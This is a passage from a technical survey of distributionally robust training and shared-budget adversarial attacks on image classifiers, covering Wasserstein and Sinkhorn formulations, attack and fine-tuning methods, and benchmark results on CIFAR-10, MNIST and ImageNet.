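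| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.725 | 0.5625 | 0.7725 |

At order 1 the budget is 0.5. Attacking three images uses 0.35, and the remaining 0.15 covers 40% of the fourth, so the total error is 85%. At order 2 the budget is $0.5^2=0.25$. Attacking three images uses 0.21, and the remaining 0.04 covers 7% of the fourth, so the error is about 77%. As the order increases, distant images take up a larger share of the budget, and the error falls back to 50% as the order goes to infinity.

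When the budget covers only 40% of an image, the worst-case distribution moves 40% of that image's weight to the nearest misclassified point and leaves the rest in place. A real photograph can't be split this way, and if only whole images could be moved, the error would be 75% at both orders. But the rule splits at most one image, so on a test set of 10,000 images the difference is at most 0.01 percentage points.

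This calculation uses only the distances, which a curve of robust accuracy against per-image budget contains, since it gives the share of images beyond each distance. A shared-budget score therefore summarizes the whole curve in one number, whereas a leaderboard score is the height of the curve at one per-image budget.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright also show what a classifier gains by training against this adversary. At order 1, the worst-case error is at most $\rho$ exactly when

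$$\rho\times(\text{average of the smallest share }\rho\text{ of the distances})\ \ge\ \varepsilon.$$

In the example, the nearest 85% of the weight has an average distance of 0.588, and $0.85\times0.588=0.5$. The average of the worst cases is called the conditional value-at-risk in finance. Minimising the worst-case error therefore means maximising the average distance of the most vulnerable images from the decision boundary.

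This pressure persists at small budgets. If $\varepsilon=0.04$, a per-image attack reaches none of the four images, so per-image training on classification error has nothing left to improve. An attacker with a shared budget of order 1 can still put $0.04/0.2=20\%$ of the weight on errors by using the whole budget on the nearest image. Moving that image out to 0.4 would halve that share. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for small enough budgets, the best classifier under the shared budget is the one with the largest margin (the distance to the closest correctly classified image) among those with the fewest errors on clean data. Per-image training guarantees only a margin of $\varepsilon$.

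### A gradient attack on pretrained networks

For a neural network the distances $d_i$ are hard to compute, so Bai and colleagues (in the 2023 paper) instead extended PGD, using the first-order approximation of the worst-case loss. With a maximum-norm cost and order 2, each step of their attack is

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\alpha\,\frac{\|g_i\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\|g_j\|_1^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

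where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at image $i$. Images with larger gradients take longer steps. A projection then brings the perturbed test set as a whole back within the shared budget. At order infinity the factor in front of the sign disappears and the attack becomes ordinary PGD.

The choice of loss matters much more than in a per-image attack. Cross-entropy gradients are steepest on images that the network gets confidently wrong, so an attack that follows them uses much of the budget making existing errors worse. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss from AutoAttack has a similar fault, because it keeps rising after an image crosses the decision boundary. Bai and colleagues cap this loss at zero for misclassified images, so the gradient of their rectified version, ReDLR, vanishes on those images and leaves more of the budget for others.

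They attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with 50 steps of each version, and averaged the accuracies:

| Attack | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, per-image budget | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared budget of order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Shared budget of order 2, logits ratio | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared budget of order 2, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

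The shared-budget attacker can use every perturbation available to AutoAttack, so the true shared-budget accuracy cannot exceed the AutoAttack accuracy in the first row. Three of the six shared-budget figures do exceed it because the attacks searched poorly, so they are not evidence that the network is robust. Only ReDLR gains from sharing the budget, lowering accuracy by a further 12 points in the maximum norm and 14 in the Euclidean norm.

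Bai and colleagues also give a quick estimate that needs no full attack. Let $C$ and $W$ be the average losses on correctly and incorrectly classified images, and $V(\varepsilon)$ the worst-case loss. If the attacker raises the overall loss mainly by turning correct images into errors, while $C$ and $W$ stay about the same, then

$$\frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}\ \gtrsim\ \frac{W-V(\varepsilon)}{W-V(0)}.$$

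With $C=0.2$, $W=1.7$ and 90% clean accuracy, the clean loss is 0.35. If an attack can raise it to 0.8, the ratio is $0.9/1.35$, or two thirds, and robust accuracy should be at least about 60%. Computing this estimate and a matching upper bound for a batch of 100 images on a ResNet-18 took 0.49 seconds, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimate is reliable only for small perturbations. At 8/255 in the maximum norm, the standard budget for CIFAR-10, the estimated lower bound for some networks was higher than their measured accuracy under attack.

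### Searching for nearby errors

The gradient attack uses the local slope of the loss to decide how far to move each image, without estimating how much perturbation a misclassification would require. The Wasserstein distributional attack, in the 2026 revision of Le and colleagues' paper, returns to the knapsack rule. It first searches for errors close to each image, then chooses which of them to include within the shared budget.

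The search runs as follows for each correctly classified image:

1. Pick the wrong classes with the highest scores, three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet.
2. For each of these classes, take up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that most increases its score relative to the true class.
3. At the first misclassified point, stop and repeatedly halve the interval between it and the last correctly classified point, eight times in all, to find where the boundary lies.
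4. Keep the nearest error found for any of the classes.

The second stage is a linear program. Write $Z_i$ for the candidate points for image $i$, including the unmodified image, and $w_{iz}$ for the weight that the attacker moves from image $i$ to candidate $z$. The program is

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{iz}\,\mathbf 1\{z\text{ is misclassified}\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{iz}=\tfrac1N,\quad \sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{iz}\,\|z-x_i\|^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

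Since only misclassification counts, the solution moves images to their nearest known misclassified points, in order of increasing distance, until the budget runs out, as in the four-image example. The distances are now estimates that can only be too large, so the resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy, as with any attack.

The allocation stage accepts candidates from any attack. For the older attacks, Le and colleagues collected the perturbed images at budgets of $\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$ and moved the errors back towards the original image by halving. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 84.59% clean accuracy and a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, this left the following accuracies:

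| Source of candidates | Order 1 | Order 2 | Per-image budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby-error search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 min |
| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% | 2 min |
| Gradient attack of Bai and colleagues | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 min |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 min |

AutoAttack is the strongest of the four attacks when each image has its own budget and the weakest under a shared budget of order 2. A per-image attack succeeds equally with any error within $\varepsilon$ of the image, but under a shared budget, extra distance used on one image leaves less for the others.

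The gradient attack of Bai and colleagues, without the second stage, left 46.71% accuracy at order 2. The extra candidates, the halving and the linear program together lowered accuracy by another 15 points, and the nearby-error search lowered it by six more. Bai and colleagues' 2023 results therefore overstated robustness to shared budgets by a wide margin.

Accuracy at order 2 is 30 points lower than under AutoAttack, although the perturbations are not much larger on average. The attack changes the classification of about 59% of the test images from right to wrong. If it uses its whole budget on these images, their root-mean-square change is $8/\sqrt{0.59}$, or about 10.4 grey levels. Some changes must be larger than that, and the search allows up to 32 levels, which is plainly visible in a photograph. A shared budget of 8/255 therefore mixes small and large perturbations, so its results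 should not be grouped with those for either size.

Le and colleagues ran the attack on 18 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, and averaged the results within each dataset. The last column gives the means of the figures they list for the gradient attack alone.

| Dataset and budget | Order 1, nearby search | Order 2, nearby search | Order 2, best other candidates | Order 2, gradient attack alone |
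|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks, 8/255 | 17.97% | 29.52% | 33.63% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 networks, 8/255 | 2.80% | 9.08% | 13.53% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet, 4 networks, 4/255 | 8.84% | 17.71% | 24.49% | 35.1% |

The CIFAR-10 average includes one ERM network, which scores zero. The other nine networks average 32.8% at order 2. The best of the nine, which leads RobustBench overall, scores 42.57%.

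The nearby-error search gave the lowest accuracy at order 2 on every network, but not always at order 1. On two ResNet-18s, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet, candidates from the gradient attack reduced order-1 accuracy to zero, while the search reduced it only to 2.03% and 1.30%. The search's 16 short steps can't reach beyond $4\varepsilon$, and at order 1 going further can lower accuracy more.

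A shared budget can also change which of two networks looks more robust. Under the minimum-margin attack with a per-image budget, the smaller network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* scored 67.46%, and a network of the same architecture from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* scored 65.84%. With a shared budget at order 2, the second network led by 40.76% to 34.73%. Part of that lead may come from errors that the nearby-error search missed on the second network. With a per-image budget, that search leaves the network's accuracy at 72.13%, while the minimum-margin attack lowers it to 65.84%. But the second network also led at order 2 with the minimum-margin candidates, by 48.23% to 44.00%. The two networks' curves of accuracy against per-image budget probably cross.

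### When a lower worst-case loss means more errors

Attacks can count errors directly. Training needs a useful gradient, which the error count lacks because it does not change when the network's parameters change very slightly. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about how misleading the surrogate can be, both for every Wasserstein order from 1 to infinity.

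The first concerns losses that always rank classifiers correctly. Suppose that, for every dataset, every budget and every pair of classifiers, the classifier with the higher worst-case error also has the higher worst-case loss. Then the loss must have the form

$$\ell(y,\text{scores})=b_y+a\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the prediction is wrong}\},\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ depends only on the true label. In other words, it has to be the classification error itself, up to scale and a constant for each class. Cross-entropy fails because it also rewards confidence. With two classes and a lead of $t$ for the true class, it equals $\ln(1+e^{-t})$, which keeps falling as $t$ grows, although every positive $t$ gives the same correct prediction.

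By the second theorem, the ranking can favor a classifier that gets almost every image wrong under attack over one that makes no errors. This holds for cross-entropy, the logits ratio loss and many other losses based on the margin between scores. For each of these losses and any positive budget, there are a dataset and two classifiers for which this happens, with the worse classifier's error rate as close to 100% as desired.

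A small example with two classes and ten images shows the mechanism. Classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on one image whatever the attacker does, but on each of the other nine an attack can push that probability down to 0.49. Classifier B gives the true class 0.51 everywhere, with or without an attack. Their worst-case losses are

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.1\times(-\ln0.99)+0.9\times(-\ln0.49)\approx0.643,\qquad \text{B:}\quad -\ln0.51\approx0.673.$$

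Training that minimises worst-case cross-entropy selects A, which makes nine errors out of ten under attack, over B, which makes none. Loss and error rate can diverge further with more classes. A ten-class network can classify an image correctly while giving the correct class a probability barely above 0.1, for a loss of nearly 2.3, whereas a wrong prediction can have a loss as low as 0.69.

These results concern the objective itself, so a stronger inner search doesn't help. They also give no reason to choose between adversarial training and DRO, because they include order infinity, which corresponds to adversarial training. The first theorem also covers ERM.

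The proofs don't establish how often loss and accuracy disagree in trained networks, because they allow any scoring function and a dataset chosen to produce the disagreement. A network trained on real photographs may be far from such cases. Le and colleagues compared a reference ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the CIFAR-10 test set and point to one that had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference at all three orders they tried. They also found individual photographs that the network with the lower loss got wrong and the other got right, but they selected those photographs to show this.

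A low enough cross-entropy does rule out errors, since the error rate cannot exceed the average loss divided by $\ln2$ (about 0.69). But the losses of robust networks on CIFAR-10 are far too high for this bound to help. In one example plotted by Bai and colleagues in 2023, the worst-case cross-entropy rises from roughly 0.7 to roughly 1.2 as the budget grows to 10/255, and a loss that high is possible even if every image is misclassified. A small improvement in worst-case cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence of a more robust network until an attack confirms it.

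For linear classifiers with two classes there is a way around the surrogate. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that minimising the worst-case error at order 1 is the same as minimising

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_*+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\big\{1,\ \max\{0,\,1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\}\big\},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. The second term, called the ramp loss, never charges more than 1 for an error, however bad, so a few mislabelled points cannot dominate training. It is not convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum in their experiments. Nothing comparable exists for deep networks.

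### Fine-tuning robust networks against a shared budget

Bai and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, tried to make existing networks more robust to shared-budget attacks with a short period of extra training. They start from TRADES and replace its per-image adversary with one of order 2:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big\{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(x,y)\big]+6\max_{W_2\text{ budget }\varepsilon}\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{CE}(x,x')\big]\Big\}.$$

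Here $\mathrm{CE}(x,x')$ is the cross-entropy between the predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. In practice, training uses ReDLR to choose the perturbations and cross-entropy to update the network. ReDLR would be unsuitable for the update because it is flat on misclassified images, so the network could not learn from them.

A shared budget is awkward for training in batches. How much of it a batch deserves depends on $\Upsilon$, the root-mean-square gradient norm over the entire training set, and $\Upsilon$ changes with every update. Each training step therefore does the following:

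1. Estimate $\Upsilon$ from a random 10% of the training set.
2. Draw a batch of 512 images and compute the same quantity for the batch alone, $\Upsilon_B$.
3. Give the batch a budget of $\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$.
4. Run 20 steps of the shared-budget attack within the batch.
5. Update the network on the clean and perturbed images.

The mean of $\Upsilon_B^2$ over batches of equal size is $\Upsilon^2$, so if the network's weights did not change between batches, the batch budgets would combine to give exactly the intended overall budget.

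Attacking in batches is somewhat weaker than attacking the whole test set at once. The original TRADES network had 70.61% accuracy under a per-image attack, 63.99% under the batch attack and 57.56% under the full shared-budget attack. The batch attack therefore produced only about half of the additional accuracy loss that the full attack caused beyond the per-image attack. For the two networks trained on synthetic images, it produced nearly all of that additional loss.

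Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs, using 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 training images for training and the other 10,000 to choose the best epoch. They either reset the last layer to random values and trained only that layer, or added slight noise to all the parameters and trained the whole network. The original TRADES network and the one from *Data Filtering for Efficient Adversarial Training* had previously been trained only on CIFAR-10. The network from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* had also been trained on external photographs. Those from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* and *Better Diffusion Models* had each been trained with 20 million synthetic images.

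The best results at 8/255 in the maximum norm, before and after fine-tuning, were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Per-image attack | Shared-budget attack, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Data filtering | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| External photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Decoupled divergence, synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
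| Better diffusion, synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks gained accuracy under the shared-budget attack but lost 1.0 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy. Per-image robustness rose by two to three points for the networks without extra data and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for those with it.

Bai and colleagues expect smaller gains for networks pretrained on 20 to 100 million images, because fine-tuning on only the small original dataset can make them forget some of what they learned from the larger one. Their less successful runs support this. When they trained every layer of the decoupled-divergence network at the higher of two learning rates, its clean accuracy fell to between 58% and 64% and its shared-budget accuracy to about 19%. The best setting for both networks with synthetic data was to train only the last layer, which limits both the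 damage and the possible improvement. The network with external photographs had the smallest gain, 1.15 points, so synthetic images as such do not explain the small gains.

Fine-tuning on the large dataset would be the obvious remedy, but estimating $\Upsilon$ from a tenth of its 20 million images at every step is infeasible, so the estimate would have to use a much smaller sample. Bai and colleagues also propose training from scratch with both a per-image and a shared-budget penalty, but they left this for later because of the computation it requires.

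The gains in the table are uncertain because the shared-budget test used 20 steps of essentially the same attack as the training, and stronger attacks now exist. The unmodified better-diffusion network scored 52.14% on that test but only 34.73% under the nearby-error search of Le and colleagues. That 17-point difference is larger than any gain from fine-tuning. Le and colleagues tested only the original networks, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain under their attack.

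Bai and colleagues also report no control trained for the same extra epochs against an ordinary per-image adversary. Per-image accuracy improved too for the two networks without extra data, so some of their gain under the shared budget may come simply from training longer.

### Who would have a shared budget

Bai and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution. Even with that knowledge, many real attackers fit a per-image budget better than a shared one. Someone who wants one particular photograph to pass a content filter cannot make larger changes to it by changing other photographs less. If a person will look at the image, the changes to it must also be inconspicuous.

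A shared budget makes more sense for an attacker who alters many images, doesn't care which ones cause errors, and can tolerate a few being discovered. Suppose an inspector looks at a random sample and notices an altered image with a probability proportional to the size of the change. The expected number of discoveries is then proportional to the average change over all images, which is what a budget of order 1 limits. If the probability grows with the square of the change, the appropriate budget is of order 2. No published study appears to have checked whether inspection works like this, and how visible a change is does not closely track any pixel norm.

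Such an attacker would not need to see all the images in advance. The knapsack solution is to alter every image whose distance to an error is below a fixed threshold and leave the rest alone. In the four-image example at order 1, the threshold is 1.5. An attacker could estimate the threshold from a sample and then handle new images one at a time.

The other argument for shared budgets involves no attacker. The images a classifier receives in use come from a slightly different distribution than its training set. Some differ greatly from any training image but most do not, so a limit on the average difference describes this shift better than a limit on each image. Bai and colleagues use this reading to derive guarantees for unseen data. They start from a result that the expected Wasserstein distance between $N$ training images and the distribution they came from is at most a constant times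 $N^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with $N=50{,}000$ and $n=3072$, that factor is 0.996. The bound for 50,000 images is therefore less than half a per cent tighter than the bound for one image, so it gives no reason to believe that a budget as small as 8/255 covers the gap between the training set and the true distribution. Bai and colleagues mention later results that avoid the dependence on dimension, but these need further assumptions about the loss and the data.

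## Sinkhorn and flow-based methods under attacks of increasing size

PGD training, WRM and the shared-budget methods all represent the worst-case distribution with one perturbed copy of each training image. In theory, this is enough for Wasserstein DRO, because some worst-case distribution for $n$ training images always has at most $n+1$ points. But real images come from a continuous distribution, so *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) questions whether training against isolated points protects against the right distributions.

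Training on one point per example is enough if the adversary finds the highest loss within its budget, since no other point in the budget has a higher loss. One point may not be enough in two other cases. Gradient ascent may settle on a poor local maximum and miss nearby points with higher loss, or the test attack may exceed the training budget, where the training objective gives no guarantee. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme version of the first case when networks trained on large one-step attacks had no robustness to PGD.

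### An entropy term in the transport cost

Sinkhorn DRO changes the price of moving images so that concentrating on a single destination becomes infinitely expensive. With a squared Euclidean cost, the Sinkhorn distance is

$$W_h(Q,P_n)=\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi\|x'-x\|^2+h\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,P_n\otimes\nu\big)\Big\},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the transport plans from $P_n$ to $Q$, and $\nu$ is a reference measure, usually ordinary volume. The Kullback–Leibler term measures how far the plan is from one that scatters every image according to $\nu$, wherever the image started. Its weight is $h$ (the papers write $\varepsilon$, which here stands for a budget). The training problem is

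$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,W_h(Q,P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell].$$

For their image experiments, Wang and colleagues replace the radius $\rho$ with a penalty $\gamma$, as WRM does. The worst distribution then turns each training image into a cloud of images with density

$$q_i(x')\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\gamma\|x'-x_i\|^2}{\gamma h}\Big).$$

WRM maximises this same numerator, so the cloud is densest at WRM's maximiser. Lowering the numerator by $\gamma h$ makes a point about 2.7 times less likely. The worst-case distribution in adversarial distributional training has the same exponential form, but with a hard limit on each image's perturbation instead of the distance penalty.

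Duality again removes the search over distributions. Up to a constant that does not depend on the network, the inner maximum equals

$$\frac{\gamma h}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\ \mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x_i,\,\frac h2 I)}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta;x',y_i)/(\gamma h)}\Big].$$

This formula averages over copies of $x_i$ with Gaussian noise of variance $h/2$ in every pixel, instead of taking a maximum over images. The exponential gives most of the weight to the copies with the highest losses, so Sinkhorn DRO is a kind of reweighting DRO applied to noisy copies of each image.

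Where the loss is linear with gradient $g$, the cloud is a Gaussian centred at $x_i+g/(2\gamma)$, the point to which WRM moves $x_i$. The gain after subtracting the penalty is $\|g\|^2/(4\gamma)$, as in WRM. The noise matters only where the loss is curved, and there it adds, to leading order, $h/4$ times the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels. This term penalises loss surfaces that bend upwards around the training images.

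As $h$ goes to 0, the logarithm of the average approaches the maximum, and the objective becomes that of Wasserstein DRO. As $h$ grows with $\gamma$ fixed and a bounded loss, the weights even out and the noise gets wider. If pixel values are bounded, the distribution of noisy copies of $x_i$ then approaches a uniform distribution over all possible images, which does not depend on $x_i$. With a hard radius, $\rho$ also has a smallest feasible value. The only permitted distribution at that value is the training set with Gaussian noise added, so Sinkhorn DRO reduces to ERM on noisy images.

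### Estimating the worst case from random noise

A training step draws an image, adds Gaussian noise to make several copies, and averages their parameter gradients with weights proportional to $e^{\ell/(\gamma h)}$. This estimate is biased, because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. Wang and colleagues reduce the bias by sometimes drawing many copies. They pick a level $k$ with probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, draw $2^k$ copies, subtract the mean of the estimates from the two halves from the estimate that uses all the copies, and divide the result by the probability of that level. Large batches are rare, so the average computation per step stays low, but the expected value matches that of the largest batch.

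For losses that are convex in the parameters, bounded and not too steep, they prove that this needs nearly as few samples as ERM. Neural network losses are not convex, and the noisy copies can easily miss the region where the loss is high. Suppose 1% of the noisy copies of an image have a loss of 2, the rest have a loss of 0, and $\gamma h=0.1$. The true value of the formula is $0.1\ln(0.99+0.01e^{20})\approx1.54$. With eight copies, the estimate is 0 in 92% of draws, because none of the copies has a high loss.

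High-loss directions are rare in image space. Noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about $55s$, but its component along the loss gradient is typically only about $s$. In *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang (2025) notes that the theory behind dual methods for Sinkhorn problems often requires a bounded loss and gives the worst-case distribution only indirectly, and proposes sampling from that distribution directly.

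Wang and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties in their image experiments by training only a linear classifier. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet turned images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and tinyImageNet into feature vectors, and both the training adversary and the test perturbations acted on those vectors. The test perturbations were Laplace noise, Gaussian noise, and PGD attacks bounded in ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. As the perturbations grew, the error of Sinkhorn DRO rose more slowly than that of ERM, Wasserstein DRO or reweighting DRO on all four datasets.

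These curves cannot be compared with leaderboard scores, because a change to a feature vector has no fixed size in pixels and may not correspond to any real image. Wang and colleagues also report that the gradient heuristics they used for the Wasserstein baseline were slow and gave unsatisfactory classifiers, so the comparison may reflect how well each optimization problem was solved more than what the entropy term contributes.

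### Entropy within a per-image budget

The Sinkhorn formula does not cover adversarial training, because the transport cost of order infinity is infinite beyond the budget. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, handle this case separately. They keep the per-image budget $\varepsilon$ and penalise the adversary for departing from uniform random noise inside it. With an entropy penalty of weight $h$, the loss for image $i$ becomes

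$$h\,\log\ \mathbb E_{x'\sim U(B_\varepsilon(x_i))}\Big[e^{\ell(\theta;x',y_i)/h}\Big],$$

where $U(B_\varepsilon(x_i))$ is the uniform distribution over all permitted perturbations. A small $h$ recovers the maximum and hence adversarial training. A large $h$ gives the plain average, which is training on random noise.

They also consider other penalties. A quadratic penalty gives zero weight to points whose loss is below a threshold, and is numerically more stable at small $h$. Another penalty limits how much the density can grow at any point, which makes the objective the average loss over the worst share of the ball, say the worst 10%. This objective does not approach adversarial training however small $h$ becomes.

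When $\varepsilon$ and $h$ both shrink, the result depends on their ratio. If $\varepsilon/h$ goes to infinity, the method adds $\varepsilon$ times the average gradient norm to ERM, exactly as adversarial training does. If $\varepsilon/h$ goes to 0, the entropy version adds

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2h}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_b\big[\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)^\top b\big],$$

where $b$ is a uniformly random point in the unit ball. In $d$ dimensions with a Euclidean budget, the variance is only $\|g_i\|^2/(d+2)$.

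How small $h$ has to be therefore depends on the number of pixels. Suppose an attacker could raise the loss on a CIFAR-10 image by 1 within the budget, and $h=0.01$. The formula gives an increase of only $100/(2\times3074)\approx0.016$, less than 2% of the attacker's, even though the worst-case increase is 100 times $h$. Training against something close to the worst case would require a far smaller $h$, and then a handful of random samples from the ball would almost never include the points that dominate the average.

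Wang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance against various attacks in supervised learning, reinforcement learning and contextual learning. They consider their method well suited to attacks that add random noise. This claim fits the formula better than one about precisely targeted perturbations would.

### Gradient ascent with noise

Instead of waiting for random noise to hit a bad region, a sampler can climb towards one. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, sample from the Sinkhorn density with a Langevin method, which adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ to every step of WRM's ascent:

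$$x'\leftarrow x'+\eta\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-2\gamma(x'-x_i)\big)+\sqrt{2\eta\gamma h}\ \xi .$$

Setting $h=0$ gives WRM. Xu and Zhu run eight copies of each image in parallel and train on their average loss.

Their second sampler, based on what is called the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao flow, also gives each copy a weight. After each move, the weight changes to

$$w\leftarrow w^{\,1-\gamma h\eta_w}\exp\big(\eta_w[\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\gamma\|x'-x_i\|^2]\big),$$

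with its own step size $\eta_w$, and the eight weights are rescaled to sum to one. A copy whose weight falls below a threshold jumps to the position of another copy, and the two share their combined weight equally. Copies stuck in poor local maxima thus restart somewhere better.

Xu and Zhu isolated the effect of noise on the search in a small experiment with points in the plane. They fixed a classifier trained by ERM and ran several adversaries against it for 300 steps with the same step size. WRM's points stayed near their starting positions, and its objective barely rose. With noise, the objective first dipped, then rose well above WRM's as points crossed the decision boundary. This is direct evidence that noise helps gradient ascent get past a barrier in two dimensions, though a random step is much less likely to find a way around one in thousands of dimensions.

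In the image experiments, they trained a LeNet-5 (a small early convolutional network) on MNIST, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and attacked both with PGD. The table gives test error in per cent as the maximum-norm attack budget increases. "Sinkhorn, dual" is the earlier method based on random noisy copies.

| Training | MNIST, clean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | CIFAR-10, clean | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
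|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 27.7 | 6.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 90.7 |
| WRM | 1.0 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 65.1 | 86.4 |
| Sinkhorn, dual | 1.0 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 21.3 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| Langevin sampler | 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 18.5 | 26.2 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sampler | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 17.3 | 25.2 | 34.1 |

The Sinkhorn methods rank in the same order under Euclidean attacks. On MNIST, the weighted sampler's lead over ERM grows from 0.8 points at the smallest budget to 10.4 at the largest, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it makes nearly twice as many errors as ERM on clean images but is 19 points ahead at a budget of 0.005. The two samplers perform similarly, so the weights matter much less than the noise.

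All these budgets are below the standard ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest CIFAR-10 budget is 3.8/255, less than half the standard 8/255. The largest MNIST budget is 0.15, half the standard 0.3. The table therefore shows how the methods respond as attacks grow, but on CIFAR-10 it covers only small attacks.

### How much of the gain comes from plain noise

Each CIFAR-10 method was trained with one fixed penalty, equivalent to $\gamma=5$, for all test budgets. The samplers and WRM therefore shared a penalty but trained on very different images. With $h=0.05$ and 20 steps of size 0.01, the noise in the Langevin update builds up to a standard deviation of about 0.16 in every colour value, or 41 levels out of 255 if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1. The Euclidean length of this noise is about 8.9. Where the loss is roughly linear with a gradient of length 1, WRM's 20 steps move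 an image by only about 0.09.

So the samplers trained on images with plainly visible random noise, while WRM trained on images that had hardly changed. WRM's training loss on CIFAR-10 was almost identical to ERM's, an example of the weak adversary that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues associate with large penalties. The samplers and WRM would not be comparable under the matching rule of Sinha and colleagues, which equalises the average distance moved.

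Training on plain Gaussian noise could account for much of the samplers' robustness to small attacks, and for their loss of clean accuracy. It is the special case of Sinkhorn DRO with the smallest feasible radius, and it needs no inner search. Xu and Zhu do not report it as a control, so we cannot tell from their CIFAR-10 results which effects come from the noise and which from searching for a worst-case distribution.

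On MNIST they did vary the penalty, testing WRM with $\gamma$ at 10, 1 and 0.5 against a maximum-norm budget of 0.10. WRM's error was 13.5%, 13.3% and 12.9% respectively, so it was still falling at the weakest penalty tested. Earlier MNIST experiments with WRM used even weaker penalties, and tuning WRM over that range might have brought its error closer to that of the weighted sampler, which was between 8.6% and 10.9% at the same three values of $\gamma$.

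The experiments on both datasets lack a baseline trained on PGD attacks, which matters more than the tuning of WRM. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network of Bui and colleagues misclassified 6% of digits under PGD at a budget of 0.3, while the weighted sampler's network misclassified 17.3% at half that budget. The networks differ, but with a gap this wide, the results don't suggest that sampling the worst case is better than ordinary adversarial training against large perturbations of MNIST. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with early stopping has 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% at 8/255, so its accuracy at 3.8/255 lies between the two. The weighted sampler's 65.9% is also in that range, so it could be better or worse.

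The experiments also used PGD as the only attack. AutoAttack would probably raise all the error rates, but nobody has measured whether it would change the ranking of the methods. The samplers are slow. On a laptop graphics processor, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 19 seconds with ERM, 195 with WRM, 711 with the Langevin sampler and 1,022 with the weighted sampler.

### FlowDRO and a continuous map to the worst case

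Sinkhorn methods make the worst distribution continuous by scattering each image. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the training images as samples from a continuous distribution $P$ and learn one smooth map that moves the whole of it. Their method, FlowDRO, looks for the transport map $T$ that solves

$$\max_T\ \mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta;T(x),y)-\gamma\|T(x)-x\|^2\big].$$

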